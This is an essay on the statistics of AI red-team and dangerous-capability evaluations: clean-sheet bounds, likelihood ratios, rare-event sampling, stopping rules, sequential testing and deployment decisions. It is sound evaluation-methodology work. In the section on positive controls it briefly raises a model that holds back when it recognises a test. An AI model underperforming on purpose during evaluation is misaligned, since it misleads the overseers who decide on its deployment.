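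A cautious bound can make a danger look smaller. The daughter of one of the three was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder depended on the test's false-alarm rate, and the test had not yet given a false alarm. Her chance was 1.8% if they used the rule-of-three bound as that rate, and 5.3% if they used the average rate from their own prior.

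A developer could make this error with an automatic grader that has never marked a harmless output as a success. If the developer uses the upper bound on the grader's false-alarm rate to judge whether a flagged success is real, they will be too ready to dismiss it as a grading mistake.

### How much a clean sheet can show

The rule of three implies that rarer dangers need larger tests. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses likelihood ratios to work out how much larger. Kaur works at the research arm of APIsec, which specialises in the security of the interfaces between programs. Red-teaming means trying to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. Kaur calls a test with no harmful outputs a clean sheet.

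She defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which one result could shift the odds between acceptable and elevated risk, given a fixed testing budget. Each test has one ceiling for evidence of safety and another for evidence of danger. For a fixed set of prompts, a result with no successes is the strongest possible evidence of safety, so it sets the safety ceiling. Relabelling or aggregating the raw results afterwards cannot raise that ceiling.

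Kaur measures evidence in bits, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to base 2. One bit is a ratio of 2, the same as one white ball in Royall's urn example, and his benchmarks of 8 and 32 are three and five bits. If *d* is the feared rate and *s* the safe rate, the ratio for a clean sheet in *n* attempts is

((1 − s)/(1 − d))ⁿ

By default, Kaur sets *s* at half of *d*. In a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, a result with no successes provides 3.78 bits of evidence if the feared rate *d* is 1%, a likelihood ratio of about 14. If *d* is 0.1%, the same result provides only 0.375 bits, a ratio of 1.3, because a model with that rate would probably have produced no successes anyway.

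To reach a required ratio *k*, the tester needs

n ≥ ln(k) / ln((1 − s)/(1 − d))

When the rates are small, reaching a likelihood ratio of k takes about ln(k)/(d − s) attempts with no successes, where d is the feared success rate and s is the safe one. If both rates are one-tenth as high, it takes about ten times as many attempts. In the running example, where d is the 5% threshold and s is 2.5%, a ratio of 20 takes 116 attempts with no successes. If s is zero, it takes 59.

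Kaur's two theorems apply this formula to a tester who can afford at most *N* independent attempts. The boundary between them is a feared rate of about

ln(k) / (N × (1 − s/d))

The first theorem shows that, for any feared rate above the boundary, some feasible number of attempts with no successes reaches the required ratio. The second shows that this is impossible below the boundary, however varied the prompts are. With 100,000 attempts, a required ratio of 2 and Kaur's default safe rate, the boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000.

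A ratio of 2 is a low standard. If the tester wants Royall's ratio of 8, the boundary rises to about 4.2 in 100,000, and for a ratio of 32 it rises to about 6.9 in 100,000. Kaur derives the required ratio from the prior odds and how bad each of the two errors would be. The next table gives the number of clean attempts that different standards require.

| Standard | Feared rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
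|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 2 for half the feared rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 95% upper bound below the feared rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Ratio of 10 for half the feared rate | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Ratio of 100 for half the feared rate | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The second row looks less demanding than the third partly because it involves a different comparison. If the feared rate is 1%, 299 attempts without a success favour a rate of zero over the feared rate by 20 to 1, but they favour a rate of 0.5% over it by only 4.5 to 1.

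The boundary in the second theorem depends on the budget and on what the grader counts as harmful. A stricter grader that counts borderline outputs raises the measured rate, which can move a category above the boundary. Kaur doesn't claim that help with any particular kind of weapon falls below the boundary, since nobody has good figures for those rates. If a category does fall below it, she thinks developers should look for other evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

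### One harmful output against a clean sheet

Kaur shows that a result with one harmful output is stronger evidence than a result with none only when the feared rate is low. For n prompts, a feared rate d and a safe rate s, a result with no harmful outputs favours the safe rate with a log-likelihood ratio of about n(d − s). Replacing one harmless output with a harmful one subtracts about ln(d/s) from this ratio. The two results are equally strong, in opposite directions, when n(d − s) is half of ln(d/s). With 520 prompts and a safe rate of half the feared rate, this happens at a feared rate of 0.133%.

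Below the crossing rate, one harmful output is stronger evidence than no harmful outputs. At a feared rate of 0.1%, one harmful output gives 0.625 bits in favour of the feared rate, while none gives 0.375 bits in favour of the safe rate. At twice the crossing rate, one harmful output favours neither rate. Above that, it favours the safe rate, because a dangerous model should have produced more than one. For example, at a feared rate of 1%, 520 prompts should produce about five harmful outputs.

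Kaur's default has a large effect on these results. She chose it because a 50% reduction in harm is the improvement that safety reports most often claim, so it suits a comparison between a model and its predecessor. For a hazardous capability, a safe model might almost never succeed. With a feared rate of 1% and 520 prompts, other safe rates give these ratios:

| Safe rate | Clean sheet | One harmful output |
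|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 14 for the safe rate | 6.8 for the safe rate |
| 0.01% | 177 for the safe rate | 1.7 for the safe rate |
| 0.001% | 185 for the safe rate | 5.5 for the feared rate |
| 0 | 186 for the safe rate | Rules out the safe rate |

As long as the safe rate in the table is above zero, the result with no harmful outputs remains the stronger evidence of safety, so Kaur's ordering still holds at this feared rate. But a result with one harmful output can be evidence for or against safety, depending on how often a safe model misbehaves. A developer who reports that one harmful output in 520 favours safety is making an assumption about that rate.

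The default also limits how much evidence one harmful output can provide. As the feared rate falls towards zero, that evidence approaches the logarithm of d/s, which is one bit if the safe rate is half the feared rate and 6.6 bits if it is a hundredth of it.

Kaur treats whether a model can produce a harmful output at all as a separate question. If testers reproduce such an output with a method that gives a false alarm one time in a hundred, the ratio in favour of "capable" is 100. A test with no harmful outputs provides almost no evidence on this question, because a model that is capable but rarely misbehaves would usually get the same result. She warns against comparing the two kinds of ratio to make benchmarks look useless, since they apply to different questions.

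### Reference models as positive controls

Nothing in the arithmetic requires a fixed list of prompts. Kaur replaces the two harm rates with the chance that a test procedure elicits harm from a dangerous model, *q*₁, and the chance that it does so from a safe one, *q*₀. After *n* independent runs without harm, the ratio in favour of safety is

((1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁))ⁿ

Suppose a skilled team gets a hazardous result from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then gives a likelihood ratio of 9 in favor of safety, or 3.17 bits. A fixed benchmark with a feared rate of 0.1% and Kaur's default would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence. If the team instead succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of safe ones, five failed campaigns give a total of only 2.92 bits. If it succeeds equally often against both, its failure provides no evidence.

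These rates are only illustrative, but they show why a high attack success rate does not by itself make a test informative. They also depend on counting campaigns correctly. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the last reply, has run one campaign. A second campaign would have to start from scratch, ideally with a different expert.

To learn *q*₁, the developer needs a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. If the procedure often fails to reveal the capability in the reference model, its failure on the new model is weak evidence that the new model lacks it. Kaur says developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them.

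A positive control also needs enough runs. If a procedure succeeds in all five of its runs on the reference model, the 95% lower bound on *q*₁ is only 55%. With *q*₀ at 10%, a failed run on the new model then gives a ratio of 2, not 9. The reference model must also resemble the model under test. If the reference model performs openly but the new model holds back when it recognises a test, a developer relying on the control would give too much weight to the clean result.

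Medical reviewers ask for similar information. When a study reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long. If researchers never ask patients about headaches, they can report zero headaches among thousands of people.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model testing across a range of dangers ordered from mild to severe. They give the tests a sensitivity at each level of danger and add it up over the levels between a threshold and the AI system's true level. If the total is *T*, the tests fail to detect that the system has crossed the threshold with probability e⁻ᵀ. A total of 3 gives a 5% chance of a miss because e⁻³ is about 0.05, which is also where the 3 in the rule of three comes from. Bova and colleagues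 acknowledge that real sensitivities are hard to estimate, and their model is more useful for showing where testing is sparse than for certifying a particular system.

### Making rare outputs less rare

Kaur says her theorems would be undermined by an adaptive testing method for which the number of attempts needed grows more slowly than one over the harm rate as that rate falls. Her theorems assume that attempts are independent and that each produces harm at the model's ordinary rate. Several recent methods drop that assumption by changing how they sample.

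Angell and colleagues began by asking models the same 313 harmful requests repeatedly. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when asked once. With 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Many of the requests had a low but real rate of harmful answers that asking once did not reveal.

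Sampling every request 10,000 times takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered version, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. For example, an answer with a one-in-a-million chance in the original and a 1% chance in the altered version gets a weight of one ten-thousandth each time it appears. The resulting estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. Under the rule of three, a tester would need about 30,000 attempts with no harmful answers just to set an upper bound at that level.

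Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, changed the model's weights instead and estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. In one family of tests, for events rarer than one in ten million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the work of training the altered model. If the saving stayed at 20 times, it would move Kaur's boundary, but the work needed would still grow in the same way as events got rarer. These two results suggest that the saving increases for rarer events, which would be closer to the exception she describes. But the results come from different methods and models, and Yang and colleagues used models of at most 2.6 billion parameters so that they could check their estimates.

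Like a test with no successes, these methods can miss a danger that never appears in the sample. If the altered model never finds one of the ways the original could do harm, the estimate can be far too low. Yang and colleagues call this under-coverage. Their method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers often lack.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes leaving the model unaltered and spending more of the sampling budget on partly written answers that seem to be heading towards the rare event. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate instead. They estimate how likely each query is to produce the bad behaviour and find that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. They use this trend to forecast behaviour across up to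 a thousand times as many queries as they tested. Such forecasts depend on the trend continuing, which the rule of three doesn't assume.

### The audit and the reporting template

Kaur applied her calculations to eight published test suites with between 250 and 2,100 items. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed for a test with no harmful outputs to put the 95% bound on the rate of such outputs below 1%. None has enough to put it below 0.1%. A model with a rate of 0.1% would get through all 520 AdvBench prompts without a harmful output 59% of the time, and through the largest suite 12% of the time.

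Comparing two models is harder than bounding the rate of one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate from 1% to 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. The chance of detecting it is 23% with AdvBench and 59% with the largest suite.

The audit is much more about the suites' size than their quality. Kaur assumed the harm rates and took only the number of items from each suite. Two of the eight suites don't measure harmful outputs. One tests whether models refuse harmless requests, and the other is a multiple-choice quiz. She includes them because people cite them to support the same kind of safety claim. She also warns that related prompts provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated prompts.

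She compared two of the suites with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. A result with no successes bounds the harm rate for prompts like those tested, but applying that bound to other prompts requires a further assumption. The real queries came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the suites resemble what attackers would type.

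In a preliminary review of nine developers' reports from 2023 to May 2025, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful cases and cases tested. Those reports are too old to show what developers publish now.

As a remedy, she proposes a template for developers to complete for each model and each category of harm. They would report the exact counts, the unit counted, the upper bound, the likelihood ratio, the smallest effect the test was designed to detect, and the strongest claim the design supports. For a very rare danger, the developer should state that clean results cannot certify safety at any feasible test size and name the other evidence it relies on.

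Kaur says that developers already have all the data this requires. That is true of the counts and the bound, which would be a real improvement on their own. It is doubtful for *q*₀, which requires running the test on models the developer knows to be safe, and Kaur lists *q*₀ as the harder of the two rates to estimate. Where a developer can't measure it, she suggests using an upper limit, which understates the evidence from a clean result.

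## Repeated testing and the choice of when to stop

The error rates so far assume that the developer decided in advance how many attempts to run. A developer could instead stop when the count looks good, carry on when it doesn't, or run the whole test again. Statisticians call the rule for when to end testing the stopping rule, and they disagree about whether a reader needs to know it.

### One record, two plans

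Suppose the developer's log shows four successes in 200 attempts, with the fourth on the last attempt. The log would be the same whether the developer had planned to run 200 attempts or to continue until the fourth success.

Under the first plan, the tail probability, or p-value, for a true rate of 5% is 0.026, as before. The second plan fixes the number of successes and lets the number of attempts vary. A result is then at least this favourable if the fourth success takes 200 or more attempts, which means there are at most three successes in the first 199. The probability of this at a true rate of 5% is 0.0094. The 95% upper confidence bound also falls, from 4.5% under the first plan to 3.9% under the second.

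The model passes at the 5% level under both plans. At the 1% level, which is the Bonferroni correction for five capabilities, it passes under the second plan but fails under the first. An auditor who has only the log can't tell which verdict is right.

The likelihood ratio for 2% over 5% is 11.3 under both plans. Under the first plan, the probability of this result is 64,684,950 × p⁴ × (1 − p)¹⁹⁶. Under the second, it is 1,293,699 × p⁴ × (1 − p)¹⁹⁶, because the last attempt has to be a success and only the other three successes can vary in position. The leading number in each formula is the same for every value of p, so it cancels when the probability at 2% is divided by the probability at 5%.

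### The likelihood principle and Birnbaum's argument

According to the likelihood principle, two results are equivalent evidence about a rate if the ratio of their likelihoods is the same at every possible rate. Anyone who accepts this principle can ignore the stopping rule in this example. P-values and confidence bounds violate the principle because they depend on results that the test could have produced but didn't.

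Chugg and colleagues criticize that dependence by retelling a well-known story. An engineer measures some voltages, all below 10, and a statistician calculates a p-value. The statistician then learns that the voltmeter reads only up to 10, so he needs a new calculation. The engineer says she had a second meter for higher readings, which means the original p-value stands. She then discovers that the second meter was broken that day, so the new calculation is needed after all, even though none of the readings was high enough to require the second meter.

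Mayo (2014), in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, gives an example that counts against the likelihood principle. A researcher keeps taking measurements until their average is 1.96 standard errors above zero, the usual threshold for a significant result. Even if the true mean is zero, the researcher is certain to reach this threshold eventually. If that happens at measurement 169, the likelihoods are proportional to those from a study that planned 169 measurements and found the same average, so the principle treats the two results as equivalent. The statistician David Cox thought such a case was enough to refute the principle.

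In 1962 Allan Birnbaum argued that anyone who accepts two milder principles, sufficiency and conditionality, must also accept the likelihood principle. Under sufficiency, the number of successes in a planned test of 200 attempts contains all the information in the data about the success rate, so two logs with four successes each are equivalent evidence even if the successes occur in different places. Under conditionality, if a laboratory tosses a coin to choose between a precise instrument and a poor one, the evidence depends only on the instrument it used.

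In the proof, a coin toss chooses between the developer's two plans, and the toss and the test count as one combined experiment. Once we know that there were four successes in 200, learning which plan the coin chose tells us nothing more about the success rate, because the likelihoods are proportional. By sufficiency, the result is therefore equivalent evidence under either plan within the combined experiment. By conditionality, it is also equivalent to the same result from the chosen plan without a coin toss. So four successes in 200 are equivalent evidence under the two plans, and p-values of 0.026 and 0.0094 cannot both measure that evidence.

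Mayo objects that the two steps are incompatible. In the large experiment, the p-value for either result would be the average of the two plans' p-values, about 0.018. Under conditionality, the analyst must discard that average and use the p-value for the plan actually carried out. On her reading, someone can accept both principles and still report 0.026 for one plan and 0.0094 for the other.

Philip Dawid replied in his *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* (2014) that Mayo had changed Birnbaum's conditionality principle from an equivalence between the two descriptions of a result into an instruction to prefer one of them. *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem* (2017) also defends the proof, and objects that Mayo defines sufficiency differently. Evans makes a separate criticism in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?* (2013).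 He thinks the theorem leaves out a hypothesis it needs, and that once this is added, the result depends on a known flaw in conditionality and is almost vacuous.

Dawid seems right that Birnbaum's version of conditionality leads to the likelihood principle, but that version is much stronger than the coin-toss example suggests, and someone who cares about error rates has little reason to accept it. Birnbaum wrote in 1975 that the unqualified equivalence had led him to "the monster of the likelihood axiom". According to Mayo, he eventually accepted the principle only for comparisons between two single values chosen in advance. In such comparisons, for example of 2% with 5%, a developer can ignore the stopping rule and still limit its errors.

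### Reporting the best of several runs

None of this helps a reader who sees only part of the data. Suppose a developer makes five independent runs of 200 attempts on a model with a true rate of 5%, and reports only the run with the fewest successes. The chance of a wrongful pass rises from 2.6% for a single run to about 12.5%. A developer that kept repeating the test until a run passed would always get a pass eventually, after about 38 runs on average.

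Switching to likelihood ratios does not solve the problem, because the counts that pass are the same ones that give a ratio of at least 8 in favor of 2% over 5%.

Reporting all five runs would correct the misleading result. If the other four runs had ten successes each, the total would be 44 in 1,000 attempts, which favours a true success rate of 5% over 2% by about 40,000 to 1. A reader who knows only that the developer reported the run with the fewest successes out of five can still correct the likelihood ratio of 11.3 in favour of 2%, by using the probability that the lowest of five counts is four. That probability is 0.052 at a true rate of 2% and 0.081 at 5%. The ratio is therefore 0.65, so the same four successes slightly favour 5%, the danger threshold.

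The likelihood principle therefore does not justify hiding runs. Under it, the developer can ignore why testing stopped, but the likelihood must still account for how the reported runs were selected. A developer sometimes has a good reason to discard a run, such as a broken tool or a faulty grader, but people look harder for faults after a bad result than after a good one. Logging every run and deciding on exclusions without seeing the pass/fail count would remove most of this bias.

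### Stopping early and reporting everything

A developer might instead report every attempt but use the results to decide when to stop. Suppose it runs 200 attempts and passes the model if there are four successes or fewer. Otherwise it runs 200 more and passes the model if the total is 12 or fewer, the usual limit for 400 attempts. Either test alone would wrongly pass a model with a 5% success rate less than 4% of the time. Using both in this way would wrongly pass it 5.2% of the time, above the 5% chance of error the developer meant to allow.

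That 5.2% applies even if the model passes at the first look and the developer never runs the second batch, because the developer would have run it after a worse result. Chugg and colleagues describe a clinical trial in the same position. The researchers tell their boss that results from 50 patients are promising but inconclusive, and he offers 30 more patients. He withdraws the offer when he hears that the p-value is 0.1. The trial ends at 50 patients, as planned, but the p-value is no longer valid. Chugg and colleagues find this disturbing because often nobody can know what people would have done if the data had been different.

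Checking the results more often makes the problem worse. In *Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences*, Pace and Salvan simulated 1,000 studies of a normal mean, each growing from one measurement to 40,000, and calculated an ordinary 95% confidence interval at every sample size. In 68.9% of the studies, the interval missed the true mean at some point. In 51.1%, two of the intervals did not overlap. With enough further data, both figures would approach 100%.

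Repeated testing distorts likelihood ratios between two fixed rates much less. Herbert Robbins showed that if the true rate is 5%, the chance that the ratio in favour of 2% over 5% ever reaches *k* is at most 1/*k*, however long testing continues. The earlier proof for a fixed number of attempts still works if we add up the probabilities of every sequence of results that ends when the ratio first reaches *k*, whether at attempt 70 or attempt 7,000, because no two of these sequences can both happen.

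In this example, the true chance of ever being misled is close to the limit, because a single failure raises the ratio by only about 3% and so the ratio can barely overshoot *k* when it first reaches it. A developer that checks after every attempt and passes the model at a ratio of 8 has a 12.1% to 12.5% chance of clearing a dangerous model, compared with 2.6% if it checks only once, after 200 attempts. To keep wrongful passes to 5% while checking after every attempt, it should require a ratio of 20.

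The guarantee fails if the developer refits the alternative to the data as they arrive. If the first 41 attempts all fail, the best-fitting safe rate is zero, and the likelihood ratio for zero over 5% is already above 8. A model with a true rate of 5% fails all 41 attempts 12.2% of the time. If the developer keeps testing and refitting, the chance of having reached 8 rises to 15.5% by attempt 126 and eventually approaches certainty. Mayo's researcher also chooses the alternative after seeing the data. After 169 measurements the best-fitting mean is only 0.15 standard deviations from zero, and it would have been even closer after a longer wait. Robbins's limit would apply if the alternative mean had been fixed beforehand.

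The developer can keep the guarantee without committing to a single safe rate in two ways. It can average over several safe rates, with weights chosen before the test. Or it can re-estimate the safe rate before each attempt, using only earlier attempts, so that it never uses the same result both to choose a hypothesis and as evidence for that hypothesis.

### Wald's sequential test

A developer can end a planned test of 200 attempts early once the model is certain to fail. Under the upper-bound rule, five successes are enough to fail a model, so stopping at the fifth doesn't change the verdict. For a model with a true success rate of 5%, this cuts the average test length from 200 attempts to about 99.

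Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, developed in the 1940s, allows early stopping in both directions. The developer calculates the ratio after every attempt and stops when it reaches an upper or a lower limit. If the developer wants to clear a model with a 5% rate at most 5% of the time, and hold back a model with a 2% rate at most 5% of the time, Wald's limits are

pass at 0.95/0.05 = 19, fail at 0.05/0.95 = 1/19

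The upper limit is the chance of passing a safe model divided by the chance of passing a dangerous one, and the lower limit is the same ratio for failing. These limits are approximate, but by the argument above, a model at the danger threshold cannot pass more than 1/19 (5.3%) of the time.

The developer can work out the stopping points beforehand.

| Successes so far | Fail if reached by attempt | Pass if no more by attempt |
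|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 95 |
| 1 | – | 126 |
| 2 | – | 156 |
| 3 | – | 187 |
| 4 | 27 | 217 |
| 5 | 57 | 248 |
| 6 | 88 | 278 |

After 200 attempts with four successes, the likelihood ratio is 11.3. If the test is still open, the model will pass if the next 17 attempts all fail. The chance of this is 71% if the true success rate is 2% and 42% if it is 5%. The order of the results affects when the test ends. If all four successes had come after attempt 95, the model would already have passed.

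By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 218 attempts on average for a model with a 2% rate and about 163 for one with a 5% rate. A test with a fixed number of attempts and the same two error rates needs about 385. At the safe rate of 2%, that is a reduction of 43%, close to the "up to 40%" that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report for their version of the test.

The average number of attempts is highest for models whose true rate lies between the two rates. At a true rate of about 3.3%, the likelihood ratio tends neither to rise nor to fall, so the test takes roughly 300 attempts on average, and about half of such models pass. A model with a 4% rate passes only about 21% of the time, although it is below the danger threshold. Any single test can run much longer than the average, so a developer needs to set a maximum number of attempts. If the developer counts a test that reaches the maximum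 without a verdict as a fail, the maximum cannot increase wrongful passes.

Wald's test passes a model only when the likelihood ratio favours the stated safe rate over the danger threshold by at least 19, so it never passes a model on data that favour the threshold, as the upper-bound rule can. If the developer can defend 2% as the alternative, the same calculation gives it both a limit on its errors and moderately strong evidence.

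### Betting against the danger threshold

E-values extend this kind of guarantee beyond two fixed rates. An e-value is a nonnegative number calculated from the data that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. An e-process is a version that the analyst can update after every observation and that keeps this property whenever testing stops.

Chugg and colleagues explain the idea as a bet. The developer starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that the true rate is 5% or higher. With 2% as the safe alternative, each failure multiplies its money by about 1.03 and each success by 0.4. If the true rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is

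0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 1.0316 = 1

so the bet is fair. At 8% the average is 0.98 and the developer tends to lose, while at 2% it is 1.019 and the money grows. Since the bet is fair or unfavourable at every rate from 5% upwards, the guarantee covers the whole dangerous range. An inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939 limits the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 to 5%.

After four successes in 200 attempts, the developer has $11.30. The model does not pass yet, because that requires $20, though it passed the fixed test on the same data. The reciprocal of 11.30, 0.088, is a p-value. It is higher than the 0.026 from the fixed test, with 200 planned attempts, because it stays valid under any stopping rule. If every further attempt failed, the developer would reach $20 at attempt 219.

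E-values are also easy to combine. If a developer tests a model and the result prompts an outside organisation to run its own test on fresh attempts, they can multiply their e-values. The guarantee still holds even though the decision to run the second test depended on the first result. If the two tests overlap in ways nobody can describe, multiplying is no longer safe, but the average of the two is still an e-value. Results of 11 and 3 would then combine to 7 instead of 33.

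A low e-value is not evidence that the model is dangerous. A bettor who never stakes anything will still have $1 after any number of attempts, whatever the true rate. Different analysts can also choose different bets and get different e-values from the same data, which Chugg and colleagues accept as a drawback. The developer should publish both its betting rule and its safe alternative before a pass/fail test starts.

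### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence applies the same idea to intervals. It gives an interval after every attempt, and the chance that even one of them misses the true rate is at most 5%, so the developer can check the interval as often as it likes.

Robbins's method starts with weights on the possible rates, chosen before the test. After each attempt, the developer calculates the weighted average of the likelihoods and keeps every rate whose likelihood is more than 5% of that average. With equal weight on every rate from 0 to 100%, four successes in 200 attempts give an interval from 0.15% to 7.9%. The danger threshold of 5% is well inside this interval, and only a result with no successes in 200 would bring the upper limit below it. Most of the weight is on rates, such as 40%, that nobody expects from a hazardous-task test. Spreading the weight over rates from 0 to 10% instead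 lowers the upper limit for four successes to 6.4%, and a model with two successes would then pass.

The weights affect the width of the intervals but not the guarantee. Pace and Salvan simulated studies of a normal mean with six sets of weights, some centred far from the truth. Robbins's 95% intervals missed the true mean at some point in at most 4.2% of studies, compared with 68.9% for ordinary intervals. Pace and Salvan also point out that independent investigators who use the method will usually agree. If a developer and an outside evaluator separately tested the same model, with the same true rate, their 95% intervals would have at least a 90% chance of overlapping at every stage.

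Companies already use methods of this kind in online experiments, according to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of recent changes in statistical practice. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) build confidence sequences for a new model's average accuracy on a fixed set of questions, so that an evaluator can stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough. They run a betting process like the one above for each possible accuracy. For a 95% sequence, they discard a value once the winnings against it reach 20 times the stake.

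Their method uses the records of earlier models to predict which questions the new model will get right, then chooses the questions that should narrow the interval fastest. Poor predictions slow the narrowing. Concentrating on a few questions also slows it, because the evaluator must then bet cautiously to allow for the questions that are rarely asked. On some data sets, choosing questions uniformly at random did better than the more elaborate rules.

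Hsu and Shekhar study ordinary accuracy, but the same calculation could bound an average success rate on hazardous tasks. A developer that adapted it would need to fix the set of tasks before testing. If it added or dropped tasks as results came in, the average would change during the test, and the sequence would no longer bound a single rate to compare with 5%.

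## From strength of evidence to a deployment decision

Suppose the developer trusts its count of 4 successes in 200 attempts and has good reasons for choosing 2% as the safe alternative. The data favour 2% over the danger threshold by 11.3 to 1. The developer still has to decide whether to deploy the model. Royall would not expect the ratio to settle that, since he treats what to do as a separate question from what the evidence shows.

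### Why the ratio cannot decide alone

The right decision depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. Mistakenly clearing a model that can write convincing phishing emails would add to an existing nuisance, while mistakenly clearing one that can plan the release of a pathogen could kill many people. A developer could sensibly accept a likelihood ratio of 11.3 as enough evidence to clear a model on the phishing task but not on the pathogen task.

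The decision also depends on how plausible the danger was before the test. Four successes in 200 are more reassuring about a small model whose predecessors all did very badly at the task than about a model that has just done well on every related test. The likelihood ratio doesn't take into account this background or the consequences of a wrong decision. It compares the probability of four successes at a 2% success rate with the probability at a 5% rate, so it is 11.3 in all these cases. A rule based only on the ratio must therefore lead to the same decision in all of them, even when the background or the consequences call for different decisions.

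Two cases with the same likelihood ratio can have different right decisions if their consequences differ. This holds even if, as a critic could object, the true rate is a fixed number and so has no probability before or after the test. Anyone who rejects the argument would have to hold that the consequences of a release are irrelevant to whether to release.

A developer can still adopt one of Royall's benchmarks as a pass mark. But if it passes every model that reaches a likelihood ratio of 8, it treats all hazards as if they had the same combination of prior odds and losses from wrong decisions.

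### The expected-loss rule

Decision theory supplies the missing step by choosing the action with the lower expected cost. Let *q* be the probability, after the test, that the model is dangerous. Deploying is a mistake only if the model is dangerous, so its expected cost is *q* times the cost of a wrongful pass. Holding the model back is a mistake only if it is safe, so the expected cost of that is 1 − *q* times the cost of a wrongful fail. The developer should deploy when

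q × (cost of a wrongful pass) ≤ (1 − q) × (cost of a wrongful fail)

Dividing both sides by 1 − *q* and by the cost of a wrongful pass gives

q/(1 − q) ≤ 1/L

Here *L* is the loss ratio, the cost of a wrongful pass divided by the cost of a wrongful fail. The left side is the odds that the model is dangerous after the data. Bayes's theorem gives those odds as the prior odds of danger divided by the likelihood ratio in favour of safety, so the developer should deploy when

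likelihood ratio ≥ L × prior odds of danger

Kaur uses this rule to set the ratio that a test must reach. In her example, a regulator who regards an unsafe deployment as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds, needs a ratio of 100. Kaur considers this well within reach of current practice at a feared rate of 1%, where it takes 915 clean attempts, but not at 0.01%, where it takes 92,097. The developer can use the formula to calculate, before testing starts, how many attempts a given attitude to risk requires.

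To apply the rule to 4 successes in 200, assume that the true rate must be either 5% or 2%.

| Prior odds of danger | Odds of danger after the test | Loss ratio 10 | Loss ratio 100 | 95% upper-bound rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 0.79 | Hold | Hold | Pass |
| Even | 0.088 | Deploy | Hold | Pass |
| 1 to 9 | 0.0098 | Deploy | Deploy, just | Pass |

If the prior odds are even, the model has about an 8.1% chance of being dangerous after the test. Let the loss from a wrongful fail be one unit. At a loss ratio of 10, meaning a wrongful pass is 10 times as bad, deploying has an expected loss of 0.81 units and holding back 0.92, so the developer deploys. At a loss ratio of 100, the expected loss from deploying rises to 8.1 units while the loss from holding back stays at 0.92, so the developer holds back.

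With prior odds of 1 to 9 and a loss ratio of 100, the required ratio is 11.1, and the model passes with 11.3. It would have failed with a fifth success, or with a safe alternative of 1% instead of 2%. A developer in this position would do better to keep testing than to argue over such a small margin. With even prior odds, the required ratio would be 100, and reaching it would take 71 further attempts without a success.

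The two-rate assumption simplifies the arithmetic. A fuller analysis would average over a range of rates and assign more harm to a wrongful pass at higher rates, since a model that succeeds half the time is more dangerous than one that succeeds 5% of the time. It would also consider more than two actions, such as release with safeguards. If safeguards prevented nine-tenths of the expected harm without making the model less useful, they would cut the loss ratio from 100 to 10. Starting from even odds, the same four successes would then support a release.

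Manufacturers face the same problem when they approve a production process from a small sample. Under the losses assumed in *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026), the best rule is to accept the process only if the probability, given the data, that it falls short of the standard is no higher than a set limit. The limit for the developer is 1/(1 + L), where L is the loss ratio. This is 9.1% when L is 10 and about 1% when L is 100. It is 5% only when L is 19.

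### The trade-off inside a 95% bound

The upper-bound rule passes the model in every row of the table because it uses neither the costs nor the prior odds. It improves on a bare likelihood ratio by giving a verdict and limiting the rate of wrongful passes. But reducing wrongful passes still increases wrongful failures, and the usual 95% confidence level sets the balance between them by convention.

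The expected-loss rule makes the prior odds and the loss ratio explicit. With 200 attempts, the upper-bound rule passes a model with four successes, where the likelihood ratio is 11.3, and fails one with five, where it is 4.4. Someone minimising expected loss would make the same decisions only if the loss ratio multiplied by the prior odds of danger were above 4.4 and at most 11.3. If the prior odds are even, a wrongful pass must be roughly 4 to 11 times as bad as a wrongful fail. If they are 1 to 9, it must be 40 to 102 times as bad. Many people would want a higher loss ratio for a pathogen.

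The implied figures also change with the size of the test. With 400 attempts, the range for the product is 1.1 to 2.9. With 1,000 attempts, the rule passes a model with 38 successes, and the product has to be below 1/136. A developer who starts from even odds that the model is dangerous would be acting as though holding back a safe model were more than a hundred times worse than releasing a dangerous one. That figure is partly an artefact of allowing only two success rates, but the trend is real, because extra attempts under this rule mainly reduce wrongful fails.

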